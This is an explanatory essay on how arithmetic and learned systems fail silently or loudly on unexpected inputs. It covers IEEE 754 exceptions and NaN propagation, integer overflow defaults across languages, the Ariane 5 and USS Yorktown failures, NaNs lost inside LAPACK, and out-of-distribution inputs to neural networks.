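# Silent and loud failure in learned systems that meet unanticipated inputs

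## What happens when a computation meets an input it cannot handle

Every computation is built for certain inputs, and most eventually receive others. A system's *default* is what it does with those other inputs if nobody has specified anything else. For example, suppose a small program computes the square root of a sensor reading and passes the result to other software. The reading should be zero or more, but the sensor drifts out of calibration and delivers −1, which has no real square root.

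A program that meets an input it cannot handle can halt, either by stopping or by withholding its result. It can flag the problem, leaving the response to a person or to other software. Or it can continue and pass some result along. Python programmers meet more than one of these behaviours by default. According to the Python manual, the square-root function in the standard math module raises an error at −1, which stops the program unless it contains code to catch that error. NumPy, a widely used Python library for arrays of numbers, both flags and continues by default, printing a warning and carrying on. NumPy's manual page *Floating point error handling* lists six settings, including "ignore", "warn" and "raise", and a programmer can switch between them in a single line.

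A program that continues after meeting an input it cannot handle may or may not show that something went wrong. Suppose it averages the square roots of four readings: 4, 9, −1 and 16. In one version, the root of −1 comes back as NaN ("Not a Number"), a special value that marks an invalid result. Adding NaN to anything gives NaN, so the average is NaN too, and anyone who looks at it knows that something went wrong, though not where. In another version, the programmer has replaced negative readings with zero, and the average is 2.25. This looks like an ordinary result, but it is a quarter lower than the 3 that the valid readings alone would have given. A silent failure is a wrong result like this one, with no signal that anything went wrong. A loud failure stops the program or produces a signal that is hard to miss.

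### Floating-point numbers, infinity and NaN

Computers store most quantities that are not whole numbers as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a string of significant digits (the significand) and an exponent, stored in a fixed number of bits. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives its value as M × 2ᵉ⁻ᵖ⁺¹, where the whole number M has at most p binary digits and the exponent e stays between fixed limits. In the paper's toy format, with p = 3 and exponents from −2 to 2, the largest number is 7, the smallest positive number is 1/16, and the only numbers from 4 to 7 are whole numbers. So 4.4 is rounded to 4, and the result of 4 + 4 is too large to store.

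Real formats have the same limits, but over a wider range. The largest finite number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ in the usual 64-bit format, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits, and only 65,504 in the 16-bit format binary16. Neural-network training relies heavily on small formats, which are faster to move and process. Calculations rarely exceed the largest number in 64-bit arithmetic, but Boldo and colleagues warn that this can happen very quickly in small formats.

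Nearly all modern processors follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, adopted in 1985 and revised in 2008 and 2019. Before it, each manufacturer had its own rules. On some machines, a programmer could check that a variable was not zero, divide by it, and still get a divide-by-zero error.

A result too large to store overflows, and under the usual rounding rule it becomes infinity. Arithmetic can continue with infinity, so ∞ + 3 is ∞ and 3/∞ is 0. Where there is no sensible answer, as with ∞ − ∞ or 0 × ∞, the result is NaN. Most later operations on a NaN also return NaN, except where any number in its place would give the same result. For example, the hypotenuse of a right triangle with one infinite side is infinite even if the other side is NaN. NaN is not equal to itself, so programmers can test for it by comparing a value with itself.

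A program can return infinity even when the true answer is finite. Boldo and colleagues give the example of √(x² + y²) with x = 1.5 × 2⁵¹¹ and y = 2⁵¹². The true answer, 5 × 2⁵¹⁰, is well within the range of the 64-bit format, but a program that evaluates the formula directly returns infinity because y² overflows.

Besides returning a value, the system can record that an exception occurred by setting an exception flag, a status bit that stays set until the program clears it. A trap goes further and interrupts the program when the exception occurs. In the C library that GNU's *FP Exceptions* documents, a trap sends the program a signal that terminates it unless the programmer has arranged another response. Whether traps are on can depend on the programming language. Oracle's C and C++ compilers leave all traps off, while its Fortran 95 compiler turns them on for invalid operations, division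 by zero and overflow. The same formula can therefore halt a program in Fortran 95 but let it continue in C.

### The five exceptions

In the current edition of the standard, IEEE (2019) defines an exception as an event in which an operation has "no outcome suitable for every reasonable application". There are five kinds, and the default for all of them is non-stop: deliver a default result, raise the matching flag and go on. (The flag stays down in one corner case, an underflow whose result happens to be exact.)

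| Exception | When it occurs | Example | Default result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | No useful result exists | √−1, 0/0, ∞ − ∞ | NaN |
| Division by zero | Finite inputs give an exactly infinite result | 3/0 | Infinity with the appropriate sign |
| Overflow | The result exceeds the largest finite number | 10³⁰⁸ × 10 in 64 bits | Infinity under the usual rounding rule; under some others, the largest finite number |
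| Underflow | A non-zero result lies too close to zero for full precision | (10⁻¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ in 64 bits | The rounded result, which may be zero |
| Inexact | The result needs rounding | 1/3, √2 | The rounded result |

The sensor reading belongs in the top row. The bottom row is surprising because it counts ordinary rounding as an exception. For example, Allred, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FlowFPX*, add Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴, to Avogadro's number, about 6.0 × 10²³, and get Avogadro's number back unchanged. Most floating-point operations are inexact, usually harmlessly, so halting at every exception would stop almost any program within a few steps. Hough (1990) used this point in *Exceptions in IEEE 754 Arithmetic* to defend the non-stop default.

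The *ieee* manual page on man.bsd.lv describes three ways a programmer can get something other than the default without a trap. In the sensor program, the programmer can check that the reading is not negative before taking the root, check the invalid-operation flag afterwards, or test whether the result is NaN. All three are easy to write, but they depend on somebody having thought of the problem, and Allred and colleagues observe that exceptional values all too often flow through the code unhandled.

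William Kahan (1997), a numerical analyst who helped to design IEEE 754, defined an exception in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754* as an event for which "any policy chosen in advance" will later give some reasonable person cause to take exception. By this definition, the difficulty is that people have different purposes. An operator who runs a furnace from that sensor may well want everything to stop at −1. A researcher with ten years of archived readings wants the calculation to finish, with the bad hours marked. Somebody drawing a rough chart might be content with zero. Each is reasonable, and whoever wrote the square-root function could not know which of them would call it.

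On Kahan's account, an exception becomes an error only when it is handled badly. No default way of handling exceptions can be right for everybody, so pointing out that one default fails in some case doesn't show that another would be better. Defaults can instead be compared by how often they go wrong, how badly, and whether anybody notices.

### Learned systems and three meanings of "out of range"

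The square-root program follows a rule that somebody wrote, whereas a learned system, such as a neural network, is a function fitted to examples. Its designers choose a general formula f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the formula's outputs are close to the examples' answers. A network that distinguishes ten kinds of animal computes ten scores from a photograph's pixel values, one per animal, and the software around it reports the animal with the highest score.

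When the network is given a photograph of a bicycle, the same multiplications and additions produce ten scores, one of which is the highest. No operation was invalid, so no NaN appears and the invalid-operation flag is not set. The network returns an ordinary-looking answer, like the program that replaced −1 with zero, except that nobody chose this substitution. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) states that a model cannot identify inputs that differ greatly from its training data without a mechanism added for that purpose.

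Saying that the bicycle was "out of range" could mean at least three things, which require different remedies.

A number can be out of range for its storage format. The value 70,000 is too large for binary16 but fits in 32 bits. The limit of each format is published, and the arithmetic unit can detect an overflow as part of the operation.

A value can also lie outside the limits that a program's authors have stated. The real square root, for example, is defined only for inputs of zero or more. In Python's *math* documentation, the function that counts the ways of choosing k items from n raises an error if either number is negative, but returns zero if k is larger than n, because zero is then the correct count. Authors can also change a limit. Since version 3.10, Python's factorial function has accepted the integer 5 but not the float 5.0. A limit may be badly chosen, or the code may not enforce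 it, but a programmer can look it up and write a check.

An input can also be unlike the data on which a model was trained, which researchers call an *out-of-distribution* input. A photograph of a street in thick fog may have the right size and only valid pixel values, yet resemble nothing in the training set. Conversely, the reading of −1 is outside the limits of the square root, but if a model was trained on raw logs from badly calibrated sensors, those logs may contain thousands of similar readings.

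The number format and the program's stated limits have written boundaries, but there is no written boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The training set cannot serve as one, because it lacks nearly every new photograph, including those the network classifies correctly. Whether an input is familiar depends on whether it could have come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and nobody has a written description of the distribution of street photographs.

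Data can move away from the training distribution in several ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines a *covariate shift* as a change in how often each input occurs, p(x), that doesn't affect how likely each label is given the input, p(y|x). For example, the pictures get darker, but a dog in them is still a dog. In a *label shift*, some labels become more or less common, but the inputs that go with a given label look the same as before. Papers define *semantic shift* differently. In the first paper it includes a label whose definition changes as knowledge grows, whereas in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) it means that new classes appear, like the bicycle among the animals. Farquhar and Gal separate four meanings of "out-of-distribution" in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is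 and Is Not*, and warn that people may believe they have made progress on such data in general when it holds only in limited cases.

Engineers can still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, usually by computing a score meant to reflect how well each input fits the training data and treating everything on one side of a threshold as unfamiliar. The threshold depends on how many false alarms they will accept to reduce misses, and another detector would sort the same photographs differently. It is also not obvious that every departure from the training data should raise an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many users would rather have a model that copes with mildly changed images than one that reports them. Kahan's point that a reasonable person may object to how an exception is handled therefore applies here too, even though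 there is no arithmetic exception.

So the three checks available to the sensor program's author have no ready-made counterpart for the bicycle. The network has no stated condition to test beforehand, no flag to read afterwards, and no output value that only a bad input could have produced. Anyone who wants the network to halt or to flag has to build the signal first. Halting here would mean that the network *abstains*, or declines to answer.

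For both kinds of system, someone still has to decide in advance which default lets people find errors and what drawbacks it has. The drawbacks are easy to underestimate. Some early floating-point systems stopped when they had to compute √−7. Boldo and colleagues call that a poor decision in general, because one unimportant parameter could end a long calculation with thousands of meaningful outputs. They also note that floating-point software now runs on board trains, aircraft and partly automated cars. In these vehicles, a wrong number that nobody notices can endanger lives, and a program that stops may do so too.

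## The dispute over arithmetic defaults: trap, NaN or substitute number

Under IEEE 754, a program continues through every exception unless somebody has arranged otherwise, and not everyone thinks this is the right default. In June 1990 the subject came up on comp.std.c, an online forum about the C language. Hough, who worked at Sun Microsystems, replied there with five reasons for the standards committee's choice:

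1. Stopping at every rounding error would be very annoying.
2. All exceptions should get the same treatment.
3. Hardware, operating systems and languages handled traps so differently that nobody could write portable software around them.
4. If even one exception trapped by default, every implementation of the standard would have to support traps, which the standard leaves optional.
5. Many real-time systems have no unexpected exceptions, so mandatory traps would be no use to them.

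The first two reasons matter most, and they depend on each other. If rounding must not stop a program, and all exceptions get the same treatment, then 0/0 must not stop a program either. But the second reason is disputable, because an invalid 0/0 has little in common with the rounding of 1/3. Oracle's Fortran 95 compiler, for example, traps 0/0 but ignores rounding. The third and fourth reasons concern the computers of 1990 more than the merits of trapping. The fifth assumes that engineers know which exceptions can occur, an assumption that failed badly with the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

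Hough also argued by reductio ad absurdum that, because the most stubborn errors in floating-point programs come from rounding, the only completely safe policy would be to abort at the first rounding error. He invited anyone who found this ridiculous to think of all the realistic applications that had been proved correct despite rounding. His argument works against the belief that traps make a program safe. It works much less well against the modest claim that a trap on 0/0 catches some mistakes and rarely interrupts a correct program, because most programs round constantly but few need to compute 0/0. Hough conceded something close to this when he wrote that, in conventional languages, most exceptions are unexpected while programmers are first debugging, so a complete system should offer traps as an option.

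### When an exception is a step towards the right answer

Some programs rely on continuing. Hough's examples include an algorithm for continued fractions, and Kahan describes a version that finds the eigenvalues of a matrix, which engineers use, for instance, to calculate how a structure will vibrate. To count the eigenvalues at or below a trial value σ, the program computes a chain of numbers

fⱼ = (σ − aⱼ) − qⱼ/fⱼ₋₁

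where the a's are the entries on the matrix's diagonal and the q's are the squares of the entries next to it. (The first number is just σ − a₁.) The count is the size of the matrix minus the number of negative f's.

With σ = 1, a three-by-three matrix that has 1s on the diagonal and next to it, and 0s in the two remaining corners, gives f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0 − 1/0 = −∞ and f₃ = 0 − 1/(−∞) = 0. One of the three is negative, so two eigenvalues should lie at or below 1. This is correct, since the eigenvalues are 1 − √2, 1 and 1 + √2. A trap on division by zero would have stopped the program at the second step. Testing for zero before each division would also have worked, but Kahan points out that it would slow every pass through the loop to guard against something extremely rare.

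Hauser (1996) argues in *Handling Floating-Point Exceptions in Numeric Programs* that responding to an exception afterwards is often easier and faster than preventing it. For example, a program that multiplies a long list of numbers can run at full speed in ordinary arithmetic and then check the overflow and underflow flags. It repeats the work in a slower format with a wider range only if one of the flags is set, which doesn't happen in most runs. This method is impossible on a system that terminates every program that overflows.

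### NaN and deferred judgment

Later arithmetic can often use infinity sensibly. The reason for continuing after an invalid operation is less obvious. Kahan argues that NaN lets software postpone judgment until more evidence is available.

Markers for invalid results are older than IEEE 754. Konrad Zuse was experimenting with similar markers by the late 1930s. Seymour Cray's CDC 6600 of 1963 had "Indefinites", and Digital Equipment Corporation later gave its PDP-11 and VAX machines "reserved operands". According to Kahan, nobody used the Cray and Digital markers because any operation on them caused a trap, so a program could not carry one through a formula to a place where it could be compared with other results. NaNs normally don't trap, so programmers do use them. Kahan adds that some operations must be able to turn a NaN back into an ordinary number, because otherwise a program might as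 well stop at the first NaN.

His example of deferred judgment is a search for a positive solution of

(tan x − arcsin x)/x⁴ = 0.

The arcsine is defined only for inputs from −1 to 1, but a general-purpose root-finder has no information about that limit. Newton's method, a common technique, draws the tangent to the curve at the current guess and takes the point where the tangent reaches zero as the next guess. At a first guess of 0.5, the function is about 0.363 and its slope is about −0.606, so the next guess is 0.5 + 0.363/0.606, or about 1.10.

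The arcsine of 1.10 is an invalid operation. If invalid operations abort the program, the search ends here without finding the root at about 0.9999. If the function returns NaN instead, the root-finder can treat that as a sign that it went too far and move halfway back, to 0.80. The function's value there is about 0.25, so the search can continue. It will overshoot and move back again because the root is so close to the edge of the function's domain. Kahan reports that Hewlett-Packard calculators had a root-finder that worked this way and solved such equations far more easily than the root-finders on most computers.

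This is a good argument against aborting, but not against every kind of trap. A root-finder that caught an error from the function and then retreated would do just as well. Kahan objects that programmers make mistakes in the code that catches errors. Scientific American's *Dealing with the unexpected* describes some evidence for this. Westley Weimer and George Necula analysed millions of lines of Java and found hundreds of mistakes in error handling, mostly code that failed to clean up properly. However, that count doesn't show whether programmers would do better at checking for NaNs, which they can forget to do.

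Kahan's *Desperately Needed Remedies for the Undebuggability of Large Floating-Point Computations* traces the usual treatment of unanticipated events to the era of batch computing, when a computer ran programs one after another and a crash simply meant that the next one started. The same treatment is more dangerous in a program that controls equipment, since nothing may be waiting to take over.

### Kahan's menu of responses

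Kahan wanted programmers to have alternatives to the IEEE default. He proposed a short menu of responses they could choose from for each kind of exception, and he had implemented part of it by 1997.

| Mode | Response to the exception |
|---|---|
| PAUSE | Suspend the program and show its variables in a debugger, so that a person can abort or resume |
| ABORT | Save pending output, close files and return to the operating system |
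| PREMT | Go back to the programming language's own rule, such as 0/0 = 1 in the language APL |
| IEEED | Follow the IEEE default |
| PSUBS | Continue with a number that the program computed in advance |
| KOUNT | Wrap the exponent and count the overflows and underflows, which preserves the true magnitude |

PSUBS stands for *presubstitution*. The function sin(x)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0, but at x = 0 it is 0/0. A programmer who presubstitutes 1 for 0/0 gets the right value everywhere without writing a test for x = 0. The IEEE default works in much the same way, except that the committee chose the substitutes, NaN for 0/0 and infinity for 3/0.

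The presubstituted 1 follows from the mathematics, unlike the zero that replaced negative sensor readings in the earlier trick, which was only a guess. Kahan suggests a test for programmers who aren't sure whether the choice of substitute matters. If they believe any sufficiently large number will do after an overflow, they can run the program with 10³², then 10⁶⁴, then 10¹²⁸, and see whether the answer changes.

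Presubstitution can help only where the hardware detects the problem. The expression (sin x − sin y)/(x − y) becomes 0/0 when x equals y, and presubstituting cos x gives the right value there. But when x and y are very close but not equal, rounding can ruin the result without any invalid operation, so the program never uses the substitute. Kahan's remedy is to rewrite the formula.

A program can continue through thousands of exceptions, so he also wanted a log of them, which he called *retrospective diagnostics*. The log has one entry for each place in the program where an exception occurs, so a loop that divides by zero a million times adds only one entry. If a serious flag such as "invalid" is still set when the program finishes, the user gets a discreet notice and can look up the entry, then ask whoever supplied that part of the software whether the exception matters.

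Sun offered a rudimentary way to learn about exceptions. Hough mentions a function in its Fortran 1.3 that reported at the end of a run which flags were still raised. The IEEE committee had intended users to learn about raised flags in some such way, but according to Hough it couldn't think of a way to specify this that made sense in every environment. So the committee specified the values with which programs continue after an exception, and left the makers of each system to decide whether to report it.

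### The case for trapping

The main argument for trapping is that an error is easiest to diagnose where it occurs. Suppose the sensor program averages a year of hourly readings, 8,760 of them, and one is −1. With the IEEE default, the average is NaN, and the operator has to find the reading that caused it. With a trap, the program stops at the square root, while the bad reading, its position in the list and the line of code are still available. If the average feeds a longer calculation, the trap also saves the computing time that would have gone into an unusable result.

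People who favour continuing accept much of this, since PAUSE is itself a trap that a person responds to. Kahan and Darcy (1998), in *How Java's Floating-Point Hurts Everyone Everywhere*, recall that a trap used to reveal the blunder to the program's user when an expert failed to avoid an exception. They object to Java because its designers adopted the infinities and NaNs of IEEE 754 but left out flags and traps. They call this combination dangerous because later operations can make a NaN or an infinity disappear before anybody sees it.

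A NaN could in principle carry some of the information that a trap provides, because its format has spare bits where software could record its origin. Such a record would have made the year of sensor readings much easier to debug, but Kahan wrote in 1997 that no software existed to use those bits.

### Integers have no NaN

A 16-bit signed integer has 65,536 possible bit patterns, and each one represents a number from −32,768 to 32,767, so none is left for NaN or infinity. A program that adds 1 to 32,767 in this format therefore has to wrap, saturate or trap.

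- To wrap is to keep the low-order 16 bits. In binary, 0111111111111111 + 1 is 1000000000000000, which stands for −32,768. The result is too low by 65,536.
- To saturate is to return the largest storable number, 32,767, which is too low by 1.
- To trap is to interrupt the program without returning a number.

The best way to continue depends on how the program uses the result. If it next subtracts 1, the true answer is 32,767, which fits. Wrapping gets this right, because −32,768 − 1 wraps round to 32,767. Saturating gives 32,766, and a trap would have stopped a calculation whose final answer was fine. But if the number is a speed command for a motor, wrapping turns full speed forwards into full speed backwards, while saturating leaves the motor at its maximum.

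Designers of programming languages have chosen different defaults:

| Language | When a signed integer overflows | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| C | No defined behaviour | Compiler options that wrap or trap; checked addition since the 2023 standard |
| Java | Wrap | `Math.addExact`, which raises an error |
| Rust, debug build | Halt with an error (a "panic") | Separate functions that wrap, saturate or report the overflow |
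| Rust, release build | Wrap | The same functions, or a setting that restores the checks |
| Swift | Trap | Operators such as `&+`, which wrap |

The rule in C can produce surprises. Because the behaviour is undefined, a compiler may translate a program on the assumption that signed overflow never happens. A programmer who knows that the machine wraps might try to detect overflow by testing whether x + 1 is less than x. An optimising compiler may treat that condition as impossible and delete the test. (For 16-bit values, C on most computers and Java do the addition in 32 bits, where 32,768 fits. The trouble starts when the program stores the result back in 16 bits, which usually gives −32,768.)

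Rust's two builds put Hough's concession into practice. Programmers get a loud failure while they are debugging, and the finished program runs without the checks, which would slow it down. But nobody is likely to have tried an unforeseen input during debugging. When one arrives after release, the check is off by default and the program continues with a wrong number.

Converting a floating-point number to an integer raises the same problem. If a program converts 70,000.0 to a signed 16-bit integer, Rust's `as` conversion returns 32,767, the largest value that fits, and a Java cast returns 4,464, the low-order 16 bits of 70,000. Swift's ordinary conversion traps, and C leaves the result undefined. In the Ada software aboard Ariane 5, such a conversion raised an error.

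### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The board of inquiry traced the loss to a single number conversion (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Lions, 1996).

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, the other was a running spare, and both had identical hardware and software. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the spare tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer. The number, which was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, was too large to fit. The conversion raised an exception that the programmers had not protected against. The unit's specification required it to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, saving the details to memory and shutting down its processor. The active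 unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later.

The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was sending a diagnostic bit pattern, and the main computer read part of it as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

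Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that could cause one, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Their belief about horizontal velocity was correct for the older Ariane 4, which used nearly the same unit. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's specification.

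The calculation was also useless by then, because it belonged to a function that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had let the function run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Engineers kept it on Ariane 5, which did not need it.

According to Lions and the board, the decision to stop the processor finally proved fatal. The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, where a spare will probably still work, but not for a software error, because two copies of the same program will fail on the same input. The board recommended that all sensors always keep sending their best available data.

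Kahan and Darcy claimed that if the overflow had followed the IEEE default, the software would have raised a flag and delivered an invalid result, the guidance programs would have ignored both, and the rocket would have stayed on course. They blamed Ada for not following that default.

One difficulty with the claim is that a 16-bit integer cannot hold a NaN. Kahan and Darcy themselves list "a huge integer" as the default for an overflowing conversion to an integer. That result looks like any other number, so the claim depends on what the rest of the software would have done with it.

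Judging by the inquiry's findings, the substitute number would probably have done no harm. During flight, the alignment function treated the rocket's movements as sensor errors, so its results were meaningless even without an overflow. It had produced meaningless results on Ariane 4 flights too, apparently without disturbing the guidance. An extreme value might still have disrupted some other calculation in the unit, but nothing in the board's account suggests that it would have.

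The specification is a bigger problem for the claim because it called for a shutdown after any exception. If the programmers had applied that rule to a raised flag, the units would have stopped under IEEE arithmetic too. Ada doesn't deserve all the blame either. Hauser confirms that the language had no way to request a substitute value after an overflow, but programmers could still deal with the problem in Ada, as they chose to do for the four protected variables.

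The overflow also happened to hit a variable nobody needed, which helps Kahan and Darcy's argument. Had it hit the rocket's measured orientation, a huge integer would have gone to the main computer as if it were a real measurement. Something similar did happen when the inertial units halted, as they should not have, and the main computer used their diagnostic bits as measurements. So the accident is evidence against needless halting, but it also shows the harm a substitute number can do when the receiving software cannot distinguish it from data.

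Investigators recovered both units from the wreckage and used the error details saved in their memories to establish precisely how the units had failed. Supporters of trapping have this diagnostic benefit in mind, although the units could have saved the same details without shutting down.

### USS Yorktown

On 21 September 1997, the cruiser USS Yorktown lost propulsion off the coast of Virginia. The Navy was using the ship to test whether networked PCs could reduce crew size. According to an admiral's memo quoted in Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), somebody had entered a zero in a database field, the computers could not divide by it, and the resulting database overflow crashed all the consoles and remote terminals on the network. Fleet officials said the ship was without propulsion for about two hours and 45 minutes. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian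 engineer with the fleet, said it had to be towed to port, but the officials denied this.

Accounts differ on how the zero got there. In Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), officials say that a petty officer typed it while calibrating a closed fuel valve that the control system wasn't showing as closed. In Kahan's version, which Scientific American quotes, a crewman accidentally left the field blank and the software treated the blank as zero. If Kahan is right, the trouble began when the program silently replaced a missing value with a number, and a later division failed on that number. If the Navy is right, the zero was a genuine entry, and the case is only about a halt that spread from one program to a whole ship.

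DiGiorgio thought the computers should have carried on. He wrote that a cheap calculator returns zero when somebody divides by zero and goes on to the next instruction, though most calculators in fact display an error. Returning zero might well have kept the consoles running, but it would also have put an invented number into a system that controlled the engines. It is hard to say whether that would have been better without knowing what the software did with the result.

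A simpler remedy was to reject the zero when somebody typed it. Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) reports that production versions of the control system had safeguards on their data fields. The Yorktown's former commanding officer said the ship's version intentionally lacked them until the installation was complete. Rejecting an entry also halts work, but only for one sailor at one field, who can try again. The Ariane board similarly asked engineers to consider confining exceptions to the task in which they occur. On the Yorktown, the bad value stayed in the database, and the crew later learned that changing it to any other number would restore the system.

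## How NaNs, exception flags and overflows go unnoticed

Kahan argued that NaN would let software put off judging an invalid result until it had more evidence. This works only if the NaN survives until a person or program checks for it. But many ordinary operations turn a NaN back into a number, and the exception flags that could have recorded the problem are often unread or missing.

### The life of a NaN

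Allred and colleagues divide the life of a NaN into three stages. An operation *generates* a NaN when it returns one from ordinary numbers, *propagates* a NaN when it takes one in and returns another, and *kills* a NaN when it takes one in and returns an ordinary value. Their tool FloatTracker, for the Julia programming language, logs all three events for NaNs and infinities, along with the inputs and the line of code.

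Researchers used a simulation of water flowing over a seabed to test a tool that logs NaNs and infinities. One setting, which roughly controls the length of each time step, normally lies between 0 and 1. When they raised it to 1.6, the map of current speeds had large white gaps where the speed was NaN. According to the log, one NaN came from subtracting negative infinity from itself, and the infinity came from an overflow when the program squared −1.515 × 10³¹ in 32-bit arithmetic. NaN worked as intended here, since nobody could mistake the white gaps for current speeds. But the log of newly generated values ran to more than ten thousand lines, so finding the cause by hand would have been slow.

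NaNs spread so reliably through most arithmetic that *NaN-Propagation* (Sharpe, 2025) uses them to map which inputs of a program affect which outputs. Sharpe sets each of the 38 inputs of an aircraft-wing model to NaN in turn and checks which of the 37 outputs become NaN. The method can fail on programs that handle NaNs internally. Most of these programs stop with an error, which the user notices at once. Sharpe considers it more serious when a program overwrites a NaN output, because the map then lacks a connection and the user gets no warning.

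### Operations that remove a NaN

NaNs often go unnoticed in comparisons. A NaN is not less than, equal to or greater than any number, so all three tests return false. If the sensor program rejects any reading below −50 or above 50, a NaN gets through because both tests are false. If the program instead accepts only readings that are at least −50 and at most 50, it rejects the NaN. The two checks treat every ordinary number identically, so a programmer can easily overlook the difference. Fog (2018), in *Floating point exception tracking and NAN propagation*, notes that reversing a condition this way does not slow a program on most modern processors.

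Allred and colleagues give the example of finding the largest number in the list [1, 5, NaN, 4]. One way is to write a loop that starts with a maximum of 0 and replaces it with each number in turn, unless that number is less than or equal to the current maximum.

| Next number | Is it ≤ the maximum so far? | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≤ 0 is false | 1 |
| 5 | 5 ≤ 1 is false | 5 |
| NaN | NaN ≤ 5 is false | NaN |
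| 4 | 4 ≤ NaN is false | 4 |

The loop returns 4, which isn't even the largest of the valid numbers. It stored the NaN as the maximum, then replaced it with 4 at the next comparison. The second program applies Julia's built-in `max` function to the list step by step. The maximum of 1 and 5 is 5, the maximum of 5 and NaN is NaN, and the maximum of NaN and 4 is NaN, so the user learns that something is wrong. A third program, which loops through the list and replaces the maximum only when the next number is greater, would skip the NaN and return 5. All three programs give the same result on any list of ordinary positive numbers.

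A NaN that is lost in a comparison can also change what a program does next. Allred and colleagues inserted NaNs into a Julia library that solves differential equations. The library printed a message that it had found a NaN and would exit, but then it ran forever. Its outer loop was supposed to run until a list of stopping times was empty. An inner loop shortened the list, but only while a certain product was less than the next stopping time. The product was now NaN, so the comparison was always false and the list never got shorter. Allred and colleagues call this case benign because the program was already trying to halt.

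Raising to a power can also remove a NaN. The usual power function returns 1 for 1 raised to NaN, since 1 raised to any number is 1. It also returns 1 for NaN raised to 0. Fog calls the function's definition an arbitrary convention and points out that IEEE 754 has another power function, `powr`. It computes xʸ as exp(y log x) and returns NaN in both cases, but few libraries include it.

Converting a NaN to an integer always removes the NaN, and Java and Rust both replace it with 0. If the sensor program rounded its NaN average to a whole number in either language, the display would show a plausible 0.

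An overflow can also disappear from the final result. If x is 10²⁰⁰, then x/x² should be 10⁻²⁰⁰, which the 64-bit format can store. But x² overflows to infinity, and dividing x by infinity gives 0.

A compiler can remove even an explicit check for NaN. Many compilers have "fast-math" options that let them assume NaNs never occur. Under that assumption, every value equals itself, so the compiler may delete a self-comparison meant to detect a NaN.

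### A NaN that disappears inside LAPACK

Much scientific software leaves its matrix calculations to two libraries. The BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) do basic jobs such as multiplying matrices, and LAPACK (Linear Algebra Package) uses them for larger ones such as solving systems of equations. Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK*, show how a NaN can get lost between them. Their example is the system Ax = b with A = [[1, 0], [NaN, 2]] and b = [0, 1], or written out:

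1·x₁ + 0·x₂ = 0

NaN·x₁ + 2·x₂ = 1

The first equation gives x₁ = 0. The second then contains NaN × 0, which is NaN in IEEE arithmetic, so x₂ should be NaN. But the original version of LAPACK's solver SGESV returns x = [0, 0.5]. It uses Gaussian elimination, which removes x₁ from the second equation and then solves for the unknowns one at a time:

1. The BLAS routine ISAMAX looks for the entry with the largest absolute value in the first column, [1, NaN]. NaN > 1 is false, so it picks the 1.
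2. To eliminate x₁, the routine GER should replace the 2 in the matrix with 2 − NaN × 0, which is NaN. But GER skips multiplications by zero, so the 2 stays. LAPACK has now split A into two triangular matrices, L = [[1, 0], [NaN, 1]] and U = [[1, 0], [0, 2]].
3. The routine TRSV solves Ly = b. It finds y₁ = 0, and should then compute y₂ = 1 − NaN × 0. TRSV skips the multiplication by zero too, so y₂ = 1.
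4. TRSV solves Ux = y, which gives x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ = 0.

It is debatable whether 0.5 is wrong. If any finite number replaced the NaN, [0, 0.5] would be the correct solution. Demmel and colleagues accept that skipping the multiplication would be reasonable if NaN always stood for an unknown finite number. But the number might be infinite, and infinity times zero has no definite value. Either way, the user doesn't learn that the matrix contains an invalid entry. With b = [1, 1], the same matrix produces NaNs, because y₁ is no longer zero. A program could therefore use a corrupted matrix for a long time before anything looked wrong.

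Small differences in the software also change the outcome. A newer version of SGESV uses a different routine for step 2, which is more likely to produce the NaN. TRSV skips zeros when solving a system in ordinary form, but not when the user supplies the same system in transposed form. ISAMAX's result depends on the NaN's position, so it picks the 2 from [0, NaN, 2] but the NaN from [NaN, 0, 2].

LAPACK's interface for the C language can optionally check matrices for NaNs before starting, but not for infinities. Some routines first multiply the matrix by a scaling factor, which is a target size divided by the size of the matrix's largest entry. If that entry is infinite, the factor is 0, so every finite entry becomes 0 and every infinite entry becomes NaN. The calculation then continues with NaNs that weren't there when the matrix passed the check.

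### A proposed rule for matrix libraries

In surveys by Demmel and colleagues, 67% of respondents called exception handling important or very important, but users' requests conflicted. Some wanted existing code left alone, some wanted help with debugging or "bullet proof" programs, and some wanted an option to turn off all error checking for speed.

"Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK" recommends that an infinity or NaN that enters or arises in a routine should reach the output, unless there is a mathematical reason it should not. ISAMAX would return the position of the first NaN, if any, and GER and TRSV would no longer skip multiplications by individual zeros. Either an infinity or a NaN would be acceptable in the output, since both warn the user and programming languages differ on which should appear.

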